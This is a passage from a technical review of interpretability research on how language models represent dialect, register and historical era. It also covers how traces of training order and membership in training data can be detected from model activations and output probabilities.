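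The probe result is weak evidence about what the models learned. Sallouh and colleagues split the data by token, so the same word could occur in both the training and test sets. They also did not compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. Each dialect had few writers, whose personal habits may have made the dialect easier to recognize. Removing function words, which together with punctuation made up about a fifth of the tokens, did not change the main pattern.

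NMI also depends on how many dimensions remain after PCA. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found layers in several models where just two dimensions held 98% of the variance. A probe on those two dimensions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the discarded dimensions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Sallouh and colleagues guarded against this by keeping at least 200 dimensions. They found that NMI generally rose as they kept more, so their averages partly depend on that setting. They required only four or five dimensions for distinct languages, which favored the dialects in the comparison, but the dialects were still less separable.

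### Overlap and dominance

The test for whether Modern Standard Arabic plays an internal role comes from *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025). They examined the hypothesis that a model understands other languages by implicitly translating them into one it saw more often in training. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) had speculated that one language's dominance depends on the composition of the training corpus. If so, activations might reveal which group was largest in the training data.

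The method gives each variety its own Gaussian cloud and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability $p(d \mid x)$ that token $x$ belongs to variety $d$. For a token whose true variety is $d$ and a competing variety $c$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x, c) = \frac{p(d \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a token from Cairo has a probability of 0.12 for Cairo, 0.18 for Alexandria and 0.06 for MSA. The ratio of Cairo's probability to Alexandria's is 0.67, so the token fits Alexandria better than its own city. The ratio of Cairo's probability to MSA's is 2. Sallouh and colleagues found that about 30% of these ratios were below 1, compared with around 50% expected without any information about dialect, and that this changed little from layer to layer. On average, seven or eight of the 25 competing varieties fit a token better than its true variety did.

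A ratio below 1 shows that two varieties overlap, but dominance requires one variety to attract tokens from all the others. Suppose there were only three varieties: Cairo, Rabat and MSA. If they overlapped equally, a token from any of them might have a probability of 0.4 for its own variety and 0.3 for each of the others. If MSA dominated, a token from Cairo might have 0.3 for Cairo, 0.1 for Rabat and 0.6 for MSA, and a token from Rabat would lean toward MSA in the same way. Clustering would do badly in both cases. The *dominance score* distinguishes them by averaging the probability of variety $v$ over all tokens from other varieties:

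$$D(v) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \notin v}\; p(v \mid x).$$

In this example, MSA scores 0.3 under equal overlap and 0.6 under dominance. In the real data, every variety stayed close to 1/26, or 0.038, the score each would get if probability were spread evenly. Sallouh and colleagues conclude that the models do not route dialects through MSA.

This is fairly good evidence against a strong pull toward MSA, but it is less clear whether the test would detect a weaker one. As evidence that the test works, Sallouh and colleagues cite a sharp rise in the share of ratios below 1 in the middle layers when they apply it to distinct languages. But Holmström and colleagues found high values of nearly the same measure in just the layers where PCA had discarded the language information, so the rise could be an artifact of PCA. A safer check would be to move the hidden states of dialect tokens part of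 the way toward the MSA average and see how far they must move before the score changes.

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) makes up most of the text in typical Arabic corpora, yet it had no special position in these activations. It may therefore not be possible to infer a group's share of the training data from how its activations overlap with those of other groups. A model's tendency to answer in MSA is also not evidence of how it represents dialects internally, because the tendency could come from the amount of MSA in the training data, MSA's more standardized spelling, or later training on what a good answer looks like.

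### Dialect neurons and dialect directions

In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) looked for dialect neurons in two Arabic-focused chat models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. They selected neurons that were often active for at least one of seven varieties (Modern Standard Arabic and six city dialects) and active for few of the others. This method counts how often a neuron is active, whereas Armstrong and colleagues had searched for language neurons by activation strength. Each dialect's neurons made up 0.2% to 0.6% of all feed-forward neurons and were most common in the last layers.

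Elozeiri and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of neurons by dividing the number they share by the number in either set. The average overlap between pairs of dialects was 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, and it was especially high for neighbors such as Aleppo and Beirut. The average overlap between Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and a dialect was only 0.09 in ALLaM and 0.14 in Fanar. The sharpest boundary is between standard and spoken Arabic, and it may reflect formality as much as geography.

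They also computed a difference-of-means direction $v^k$ from MSA to each dialect $k$, using hidden states averaged over the tokens of each sentence. The sentences were parallel, so most of the content cancels in the subtraction. To see how much of this direction the dialect neurons could produce, they used the fact that each neuron adds some multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. If $S$ is the space these vectors span, the coverage at one layer is

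$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_S(v^k) \rVert^2}{\lVert v^k \rVert^2}.$$

Over all layers, coverage was between 5% and 21%, depending on the model and dialect. The dialect neurons were less than 1% of all neurons, but the same number of random neurons from the same layers covered 3% to 19%. Random neurons cover this much because $k$ random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions cover $k/d$ of a random vector on average, so 400 neurons would cover 10% of a vector with 4,000 entries. In ALLaM, only the neurons for Cairo and Beirut covered clearly more than the random ones. In Fanar, the neurons for all six dialects did, by two to five percentage points. The dialect neurons are related to the direction, but most of it lies outside the space they span.

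The researchers then tried to make the models write in dialect. With prompts in MSA, multiplying the activations of the dialect neurons had no effect. Adding the dialect direction to the hidden states worked, but unevenly. Another language model rated the authenticity of the dialect from 1 to 5, and ALLaM's answers averaged 4.1 for Egyptian and 4.0 for Moroccan, but only 2.6 for Saudi and 2.3 for Qatari. Fanar never averaged above 2.3 for any dialect. When the prompt was already in dialect, scaling the neurons sometimes helped, but adding the direction usually helped more. These interventions sometimes lowered the quality of the answers. Human raters found Fanar's Moroccan answers more authentic with the direction added (3.3 compared with 1.5), but much less fluent (2.2 compared with 3.9).

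Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that dialects can be steered mainly through distributed directions. Their comparison puts neuron steering at a slight disadvantage, because multiplying an activation close to zero leaves it close to zero. A neuron for Egyptian Arabic may be almost inactive on an MSA prompt, so scaling it would do little even if it could produce Egyptian when active. Setting the neurons to their typical values on Egyptian text would be a fairer test.

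How easily a dialect can be steered is a poor measure of how much of it the model saw in training, because weak steering has many possible causes. The weak results for Saudi and Qatari could mean that Gulf dialects were rare in the training data. Elozeiri and colleagues suggest another cause, that they had fewer sentence pairs for some dialects. But they had 12,000 pairs for Doha, as many as for Cairo, and the Cairo direction was already stable with 4,000. They also chose the settings by experimenting on Egyptian and Moroccan, which may have favored those dialects.

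### Why city averages separate when tokens do not

When Elozeiri and colleagues plotted the mean hidden states for ten cities, the cities fell into clear geographic groups in three Arabic-focused models. Beirut was near Aleppo, Riyadh was near Jeddah, and Rabat and Tunis were far from the Gulf. These groups seem to contradict the heavy overlap that Sallouh and colleagues found.

Averaging can explain much of the difference. Suppose two dialects differ by $\delta$ along some direction, and single tokens vary along it with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ independent tokens has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\delta = 0.2\sigma$, a threshold halfway between the dialects correctly classifies 54% of single tokens, 84% of averages over 100 tokens and 98% of averages over 400. Tokens in a sentence are not independent, so accuracy improves more slowly with $n$, but averaging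 over a whole collection can still reveal very small differences. Parallel sentences also help, because every city's average then covers the same content.

The studies also differ in the dialects and models they cover. Ten cities are easier to tell apart than 26 varieties that include close neighbors such as Rabat and Fes. ALLaM and Fanar were developed for Arabic, while mGPT and BLOOM cover dozens of languages. Running both analyses on the same models and cities would show how much each difference matters. Until then, an investigator can expect to recognize the dialect of a whole collection far more easily than that of a single word.

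### Similar hidden states, unequal answers

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compares reasoning problems written in African American English with the same problems in Standard American English. It also alters the standard problems in other ways that keep the meaning, such as translating them or introducing typing errors. Of all these changes, switching to African American English changed the final hidden states least, as measured by cosine similarity, but lowered accuracy most, by 3.09 percentage points compared with 0.04 to 1.23 for the others.

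A logistic probe could also decode dialect, with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models tested, from the hidden state that the model uses to produce its answer. Hidden states can be easy to separate even when their cosine similarity is high. For example, the vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but the sign of the second entry distinguishes them. Cosine similarity is especially uninformative in many language models because their hidden states share a large common component. Holmström and colleagues found average similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random hidden states. The probe's accuracy is not surprising, since a classifier that counts letters would probably do about as well because of spellings like "buildin".

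Yang also found that the models predicted African American English less well. The average loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher, so the typical probability of the correct next token was lower by a factor of about 1.75. A higher loss would be expected if the dialect were rarer in the training data, but any unfamiliar spelling also raises the loss, and even a model trained on many African American tweets may have seen few mathematics problems in that dialect. Yang trained no models and so could not determine where in training the gap arises.

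Probes can also detect a difference in a model's hidden states that has no visible effect on its output. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), a Gemma 3 model was prompted to write introductions to research articles as a British or a Chinese academic. Probes could distinguish the two personas from the hidden states, although the generated texts as a whole showed no statistically detectable difference. However, the persona instruction was part of the model's input, so the probes may have partly detected the instruction rather than a style of writing.

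### Register with the topic held fixed

Register has no equivalent of the Arabic city corpus, so researchers have controlled for topic in other ways. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used words that have both a literal and a slang meaning. "Fire" is literal in a sentence about London 300 years ago and slang in "That movie was straight fire." They collected such sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian and recorded sparse-autoencoder features at the target word in Gemma 2-9B. They scored each feature by the share of slang uses in which it was active minus the share of literal uses in which it was active.

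Of the top 100 features in each language, nine were common to all three languages in one layer and ten in a deeper one. When the labels were shuffled 10,000 times, the average number of shared features was 0.74 and the maximum was 7, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But about 90% of the top features in each language were not shared by all three.

Adding the shared features' directions to the hidden states made the model's writing less formal. This also worked in six languages not used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic. On a scale from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal), the average for these six languages fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. The model evidently uses something common to informal language across these languages. It may not be register alone, as Kialy and colleagues acknowledge, because sentences that use the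 same word about a fire in London and an exciting film also differ in meaning, topic and emotion. Using the same word in both sentences rules out only the word itself as the explanation.

Pairs of passages with the same content allow a more controlled comparison. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, wrote scenes and had a model narrate them either freely or by showing emotions through gestures and images without naming them. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2-9B, they found a single feature that could switch the writing from naming emotions to showing them. They found no such feature for free indirect discourse, in which a narrator takes on a character's voice, so some literary techniques may be easier to isolate than others.

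Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, kept the topic roughly constant without writing any pairs. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and averaged the hidden states of each answer. They used PCA to find the two directions along which the answers differed most. To name a direction, they generated text with it added or subtracted and asked another model to describe the difference in one word, such as "formality".

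They compared these names with the style controls that people said they would want for each prompt. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched a request, compared with 38.4% when they applied PCA to embeddings of the answers' text alone. However, the activation method had an advantage, because adding a direction to the hidden states exaggerates the style before the other model names it. A label like "formality" might also match requests for almost any prompt. Comparing the labels with requests for a different prompt would show how much of the 72.8% is due to such general terms.

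Only 35.3% of the directions matched for DeepSeek-7B-Chat, whose answers differed mainly in structure and formatting. As with clustering, this was not the kind of variation the researchers wanted. Mallavarapu and Gu did not control for length or formatting in the other models either, so some of the directions labeled as styles may partly reflect bullet points or longer answers.

Because the model wrote all the answers itself, this method reveals which styles it has learned are plausible for a prompt. But those styles come from both the original training data and later training as an assistant, and the method cannot separate the two. None of these studies compares speech with writing. Talk transcripts paired with articles by the same speakers on the same subjects would be good material for that comparison.

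### From separability to the training mixture

Running the same sentences through models with different training data gives better evidence about the effect of the mixture. Holmström and colleagues did this for 21 models, using parallel sentences in ten languages. One of their measures is based on how often the five nearest neighbors of a token's hidden state belong to other languages. It ranges from 0 (languages completely separate) to 1 (completely mixed). OPT-6.7B, whose training data was mostly English, scored 0.15. The multilingual BLOOM-7.1B scored 0.40, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.63.

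The languages were most separate in the model that had seen the least of them. This may be because a model with little training in a language can represent little more than its script and spelling, while a model that has learned the language can place words near their translations. If the same holds for dialects, a clearly separate cluster could mean that a dialect was rare in the training data, and heavy overlap could mean that the model had learned it well.

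These models also differ in size, design and tokenizer, so the training data may not be the only cause. A comparison within one model is cleaner. Fine-tuning BLOOM's smallest version to follow instructions raised its score from 0.25 to 0.37, so further training can change the overlap even when the architecture stays the same. The evidence on dialects is thinner so far. Sallouh and colleagues included ArabianGPT, a model trained mostly on Arabic, and found that dialects stayed fairly separate until its later layers and then merged abruptly. In Llama 3.1 8B, separability was fairly stable across layers. With only one Arabic-focused model and no matched control, we can't tell whether the Arabic training caused ArabianGPT's pattern.

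## Eras of writing and the order of training

A text's era is harder to study than its dialect because every text has three dates: when someone wrote it, what period it describes, and when the model trained on it. For example, a historian might write a book in 1990 about the corn trade of the 1840s, and a model might train on it in the last week of a run in 2025. The book's wording contains evidence of the first two dates but not the third.

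Developers usually shuffle their data, so within one stage of training a text's age is unrelated to its position in the order. Age and position become linked if a later stage uses newer text. Age is also linked to membership in the training data, because text written after the developer collected the data can't be in it. This link can confound membership tests.

The time a text is about seems to be the easiest of the three to find in activations. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) used linear probes to recover the period a prompt was about from the hidden states of seven models, and probes with shuffled labels stayed at chance. In Gemma2-2B, the probes did best at layer 1 of 26 when a phrase in the prompt stated the time, and 38% of the way through the network when the prompt only implied it. The peak at layer 1 suggests the probe relied mostly on the words of the phrase.

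### The present year implied by verb tense

People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2050 there will be", and the year at which they switch tense depends on when they are writing. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used this to estimate where a model's training data ends. They gave models the prompt "In [year] there" for a range of years and compared the probabilities of the possible next words. The implied present is the first year $y$ for which

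$$p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will}).$$

The test covered 13 base models, which have had no later training as assistants. The implied year differed from the year of the data cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 for an older method based on perplexity.

The average error of 0.85 years is not much better than the 1.15 years that guessing 2023 every time would give, because the 13 models have only two cutoff years, 2020 for five models and 2023 for eight. The test also separated the two groups completely, which is more convincing. The implied year was 2019 or 2020 for every model with a 2020 cutoff, and between 2021 and 2024 for the others. It was a year or two too early for eight of the models, perhaps because people had not yet written much about the last months before the cutoff.

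The researchers also tracked the implied year through the training of two OLMo 2 models. Pretraining used a large collection of web text in the first stage and a smaller, more carefully chosen mix in the second. For comparison, the researchers applied the same rule to counts of years and tenses in each stage's data, without a neural network.

| Source of the estimate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
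| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of years and tenses in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The implied year was fairly stable within each stage and moved when the data changed, in the same direction as the counts. This is good evidence that the data caused the shift. But the newer text also came last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its age from the effect of its position. The second stage was smaller, so it probably had this much influence partly because it came last.

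All of these estimates come from output probabilities. Van Adrichem and colleagues also examined the hidden states of OLMo2-7B as it ran on two prompts with different years. At the last token of the year, they found a single direction in the hidden state that affected the predicted tense. When they copied the value along that direction from one run into the other, the predicted tense followed the copied year. This worked in layers 4 to 22, and they found no such direction in a network with random weights. In the early layers, it also worked over 90% of the time when the copied value came from a four-digit number that was not a date. The direction therefore encodes the year mentioned in the prompt, which is the time the text is about. The experiment did not show where the model stores the boundary between past and future, which depends on the age of the training data.

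The year a model gives when asked for the current year can differ from the year its verb tenses imply. The OLMo 2 base models gave answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, and they answered 2023 only after fine-tuning on instructions. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data, the 1B model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) named a different year, the answer matched it for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the tense matched for only 1.7%. The gap was smaller in some other models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, where the tense matched for 53.3% of the years. Verb tense is generally a better guide to the age of a model's pretraining data than the model's answer, which a developer can change with one line of text.

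### Predicting and imitating the past

Models trained on a single period are easy to tell apart by their predictions. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (*Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, 2025) trained small models from scratch on 10 million tokens from each of five consecutive periods between 1750 and 1940. Every model had its lowest perplexity on unseen text from its own period, and perplexity rose steadily on text from earlier and later periods. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same five collections, but its original training data still affected its predictions. The version fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820 gave "pound" as the most likely ending for a sentence about cars.

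*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested a different ability, writing in the style of a period. The researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. Another model, trained to date prose, placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 passages, the estimated dates were close to those of real books. Human readers could still often identify the authentic text. Given one authentic passage and three from models, they picked the authentic one 56% of the time and the output of a fine-tuned model 30% of the time, compared with 25% for each by guessing.

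More recent models do much better. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. They scored some models by the probabilities they gave to authentic answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones. They also had models answer freely, then used one judge to date the style and another to score the content. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion weights and was trained only on text from before 1931. The table gives some results.

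| Model | Fill-in questions right, judged by probability | Years too modern, writing freely | Score for writing passages (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5% | 30.2 | 12.6 |
| Talkie-1930, tuned for instructions | 37.4% | 12.6 | 32.9 |
| Talkie trained on web text, base | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 105.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 4.0 | 71.4 |

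The two Talkie base models are the same size, so the gap between 39.5% and 18.2% is probably due to their training data. As with the small models, the predictions contain a trace of the period. But GPT-6 Astra, which was surely trained on plenty of modern text, was far better than Talkie-1930 at matching a requested date. A model's skill at imitating writing from 1884 is therefore a poor measure of how much of its training data dates from then. Talkie-1930 may sound too modern because more of the surviving books come from the end of the period.

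GPT-6 Astra's writing was still easy to distinguish from authentic passages. A classifier gave it 23.7 on a scale where authentic passages would score 100. Underwood and colleagues observe that recent models exaggerate, for example by filling nineteenth-century dialogue with "thee" and "thou". All three studies used only the models' outputs, so they don't show how the models represent a period internally.

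### Dating a text from hidden states

An early method for dating text came from historians' work on newspapers. Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on nineteenth-century articles, each preceded by its year of publication. To date a passage, they masked the year and had the model predict it. For a sentence from 1856 about the Crimean War, the top predictions were 1854, 1855 and 1856. The model computes these predictions from the hidden state at the masked position, so that state must contain information about the date. However, this model was trained to predict the year, so the result doesn't show that models trained without dates represent it.

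An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, looked for representations of historical period in the hidden states of ordinary models. They instructed Qwen2.5-14B to do the same tasks in the style of four eras of English, from Old to Modern, and repeated this for Chinese. In both languages, the average hidden states for the eras formed a smooth curve in chronological order when plotted in two dimensions. Adding the Early Modern direction to the hidden states made the model write "thou" and "hath".

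The points on the curve come from the model's own imitations, so they may not match how it processes authentic texts. The eras are also very broad. Old English shares so little vocabulary with today's English that word counts alone would easily separate the two. "Modern" starts in 1700, so it would group the York solicitor's letter of 1868 with an email from last week. A more useful test for an archive would be to distinguish the 1860s from the 1890s in texts of one genre on similar subjects.

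Running the same old text through models trained up to different years separates the date of writing from the date of training. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (Murugaboopathy, Alam et al., 2026) did this in order to use text as evidence about conditions before an event, without later knowledge leaking in from the model. It encoded Wikipedia pages about cities, written before an earthquake, with models trained before and after it. Later knowledge might have moved the pages of damaged cities closer to words about disasters, relative to the pages of similar cities elsewhere, but no such shift appeared. A weak shift could have gone unnoticed, because when the method was tested on text with explicit labels, the result depended heavily on how the token vectors were combined.

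### A known training order

In the strongest experiment on training dates, the other two dates make no difference. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias such as "sjdhf". A typical item was the question "When was sjdhf born?" with the answer "1st century BC". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

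They then gave the model questions in a form that was not used in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its hidden states before it answered. Every alias had the same number of tokens, so all the prompts were the same length. For each group $i$, they averaged the hidden states into a centroid $c_i$. The *recency direction* is the average of $c_1 - c_6$ over several runs and questions. The six centroids lay in exactly the order of training along this direction, and roughly on a straight line.

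Some of this follows from the method, because a direction computed from the first and last centroids will separate those two. But the method doesn't guarantee that the four in between will be in order, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. The researchers also plotted two runs, with different aliases, that they had not used to compute the direction. All six centroids were in order in both runs, which would happen by chance 1 time in 720 for each. The lines from separate runs were roughly parallel, so the direction may already have existed in the model before fine-tuning.

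Probes also worked on single aliases, which matters because averages can separate even when individual cases overlap heavily, as with the Arabic dialects. A logistic probe distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on aliases the probe had not been trained on. Neighboring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. Clustering would probably have missed these differences, because the plane that best fits the six centroids contains only 1.13% of the variance in the hidden states. In a two-stage version of the experiment, the groups also overlapped completely along the two main directions of variation.

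Krasheninnikov and colleagues also took a model that they had fine-tuned on two groups in turn and trained it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this extra training, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The model could therefore use the information in its own computations, but it needed training to report it, and the experiment doesn't show that it had used the information before that training.

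When the researchers trained the model again on one of the six groups as a seventh stage, that group's centroid moved to the most recent end, so the direction doesn't track when the model first saw a group. The centroids of later groups sometimes moved too, and their order reversed. When the researchers gave one group 15 passes instead of five, its centroid moved further toward the recent end, so the direction reflects the amount of training as well as its timing.

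Extra training on all six groups shuffled together reduced the signal, mostly in the first few passes, but did not erase it. After 30 passes, the centroids were still in their original order and the probe was correct about 63% of the time. This persistence complicates the idea that the direction measures recency, because by then the model had seen every group equally recently. The researchers suggest that the distinction remained because it did no harm, so nothing in training pushed the model to remove it.

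The table shows how well probes separated the first group from the last in the main variants and sanity checks.

| Setting | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, random aliases | over 90% |
| The same after 30 mixed passes | about 63% |
| Aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse", varied wording | about 80% |
| The same after 30 mixed passes | about 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training only a small set of added weights | about 85% |
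| All groups mixed from the start | 50% |
| Model without the fine-tuning | 50% |
| Shuffled labels | 50% |

The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. A single pass through five times as many different examples gave the same accuracy as five passes through the original ones, so repetition did not cause the effect.

### Why random aliases make the evidence stronger

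With natural text, a probe that separates early training data from late data may be detecting differences in the text itself rather than the order of training. If a developer saves recent news and carefully edited text for the last stage, the probe could succeed by detecting new names or good prose, even on a model trained on neither set.

A random alias such as "sjdhf" gives no hint of whether a person belongs to the first group or the sixth, so a classifier that sees only the prompts should do no better than guessing on new aliases. The check on the model without the fine-tuning confirms that its hidden states don't reveal the group either. The check with mixed training shows that learning about the people is not enough to make the groups distinguishable. The only systematic difference left is the order in which the model saw the groups, so this result comes closer to isolating a trace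 of training than most of the probe results in earlier sections.

The trace is tied mainly to the people rather than to individual training items. In a separate experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training.

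### Simpler explanations for the trace

Training must change something that the probe can detect, possibly just the length of the hidden-state vectors. At the last token of the prompt, where the probes did well, the vectors were on average about 4.5% longer for the later group. But at another position the lengths were nearly identical, and a probe was still right about 70% of the time.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested such explanations by balancing the data. They divided the range of each of six hidden-state statistics, including the state's length and largest entry, into bins. They then discarded examples until each combination of bins contained equal numbers of early and late aliases, and trained a new probe on the rest. For comparison, they trained another probe after discarding the same number of examples at random. The balanced probe did about as well as the comparison probe at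 most of the last ten token positions, so these statistics explain little of the result.

They did the same with seven statistics of the output scores that reflect the model's confidence, such as the entropy of its next-token probabilities, and again found an extra effect at only two positions. They then had the model write 20 continuations of each prompt and balanced measures of how uncertain and varied these were. This lowered accuracy at most positions by several percentage points, but accuracy remained far above chance.

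*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a short online post, proposes another explanation. It showed that in the later layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a linear function of a token's hidden state estimates how strongly the model had predicted that token, accounting for over 60% of the variation. If the model predicts the later letters of recently learned aliases better, a probe could use this to identify those aliases. The post did not test this explanation on the fine-tuned models of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. They had also balanced the probabilities of previous tokens, however, and this had almost no effect at most positions, which counts against the explanation.

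These tests make it unlikely that any single simple statistic explains the signal, but a combination still could, because the researchers balanced each set of statistics separately and only in the two-stage model. The researchers also say that the direction may reflect a broader notion of confidence. In their plots, aliases the model had never seen lay at one end, and a direction computed only from seen and unseen groups also put the stages in order. If the direction reflects familiarity, it is still a trace of training, but "timestamp", the researchers' word for the signal, would be somewhat misleading.

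### From fine-tuning to an unknown training history

All of these results come from fine-tuning models with at most 8 billion weights on small, artificial datasets. In ordinary pretraining, shuffling scatters most subjects throughout the run. Text about Napoleon, for example, appears from beginning to end, so he has no single training date. Only people and topics that appear a few times could have one.

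Ordinary pretraining leaves a trace of its order in a model's outputs. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the rank correlation between a passage's position in training and the probability the finished model gave it. They used the Pythia and OLMo families, whose training order is public. Later passages had slightly higher probabilities, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, position explains only about 1% of the variation in rank, so the method can't date a single passage, but it gives clear results over many thousands.

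This design has the same advantage as random aliases, because shuffling assigns each passage its position at random. A second Pythia model, trained on nearly the same text in a different order, showed a correlation near zero. The method also exposed a mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that many researchers use to study training. The model's probabilities matched the training order of the version of the data that still contained duplicates. The order of OLMo's first pass through its data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens.

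*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) explains that later text has an advantage because the model forgets gradually and has had less time to forget it. When a passage was inserted into the training of OLMo-2 7B, the loss on it fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 by step 200.

Kuditipudi and colleagues used the exact passages from training, while the strong result in the fine-tuning experiment came from new questions about the same people. For exact training questions, the activation signal in that experiment was weak and disappeared after mixed training. The Kuditipudi result therefore does not confirm that the recency direction exists in pretrained models.

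Using the direction on an unknown training history would be harder still, because a probe needs labeled examples and an investigator who doesn't know the order has none. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that an investigator could fine-tune a copy of the model in known stages, find the recency direction, and see where people and topics from the original training fall along it. This might work because, in their experiment, a direction computed from only the last two groups also put the earlier groups in order, but they did not try it. The main difficulty is that extra training also moves a group toward the recent end, so a name that was common early in training might look more recent than a rare one from the last week.

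Because Pythia's training order is public, researchers could choose rare names that occur equally often, some only in the first tenth of training and some only in the last, and test whether a direction from staged fine-tuning separates them. The data was shuffled, so the two sets of names should not differ in any other systematic way.

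## Telling whether a text or a collection was in the training data

The experiments on training order worked because a random alias gives no hint of the group it belongs to. With real letters, novels and benchmark questions, the texts that were in the training data (members) may differ in date, style or formatting from those that were not (non-members). Researchers have tested most published detectors on texts with such differences, so it is hard to know whether the detectors respond to membership or to the differences.

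### Scores from the model's predictions

The simplest test uses the model's average loss on the text,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the test flags any text whose loss is below a threshold. But texts differ far more in how predictable they are than in how much training lowered their loss. A demand for rent made up of stock phrases has a low loss even if the model never saw it, and a training text full of unusual surnames may have a high loss.

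Later methods therefore try to correct for how predictable the text is. One divides the model's perplexity by the compressed file size of the text. Some subtract a second model's loss on the same text, and others change a few words and check whether the loss rises. Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

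A recent correction comes from Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*. It subtracts a multiple of the entropy $H(x)$, the model's average uncertainty about the next token:

$$C(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \lambda H(x).$$

Suppose two letters both have a loss of 2.0, but the first has an entropy of 1.0 and the second has an entropy of 2.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their scores are 1.5 and 0.75. The model did better on the second letter than its uncertainty would suggest, which is better evidence that it had seen the words before. If members and non-members have the same average entropy, subtracting the entropy term leaves the average gap between them unchanged. It also reduces the noise around that gap, provided that loss and entropy rise and fall together and $\lambda$ is not too large. The name comes from the formula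 for free energy in physics, which has the same form.

All of these scores use only the model's output probabilities. Activations might contain more evidence, since two texts with the same loss can produce very different hidden states.

### Probes, attention and member neurons

The activation methods described here all use labeled examples to train a classifier or select neurons, so the investigator must already know some texts that were in the training data and some that were not.

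The most direct approach is to train a probe to distinguish texts in the training data (members) from other texts (non-members). Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) did this in *LUMIA*. They averaged the hidden states over a text's tokens at each layer and trained a separate probe for each layer. They call the probes linear, but used small neural networks. For most datasets, they trained on 80% of a set of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and tested on the rest. They reported the AUC of the best layer.

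Attention is another possible source of evidence. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token a head computes weights that determine how much information to take from each position in the text. In a head's attention matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, measured how these matrices change from one layer to the next. One of their features is the movement of each token's center of attention,

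$$c_i = \sum_j j\,A_{ij}.$$

If a token attends equally to positions 2 and 4 in one layer and to positions 8 and 10 in the next, the center of its attention moves by 6, from 3 to 9. Other features compare the attention weights before and after a change to the text, such as dropping tokens or putting an unrelated passage in front. A small neural network then uses all the features to classify the text. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, it detected 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% for a Llama model with 13 billion weights.

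Zaree and colleagues give two opposite reasons why changing the text should help identify members, the texts that were in the training data. In one place they expect the model's attention to shift more for members than for non-members, because the change turns members into non-members. In another they expect it to shift less. A classifier trained on labeled examples can use a difference in either direction, so we can't tell from its accuracy which explanation is right.

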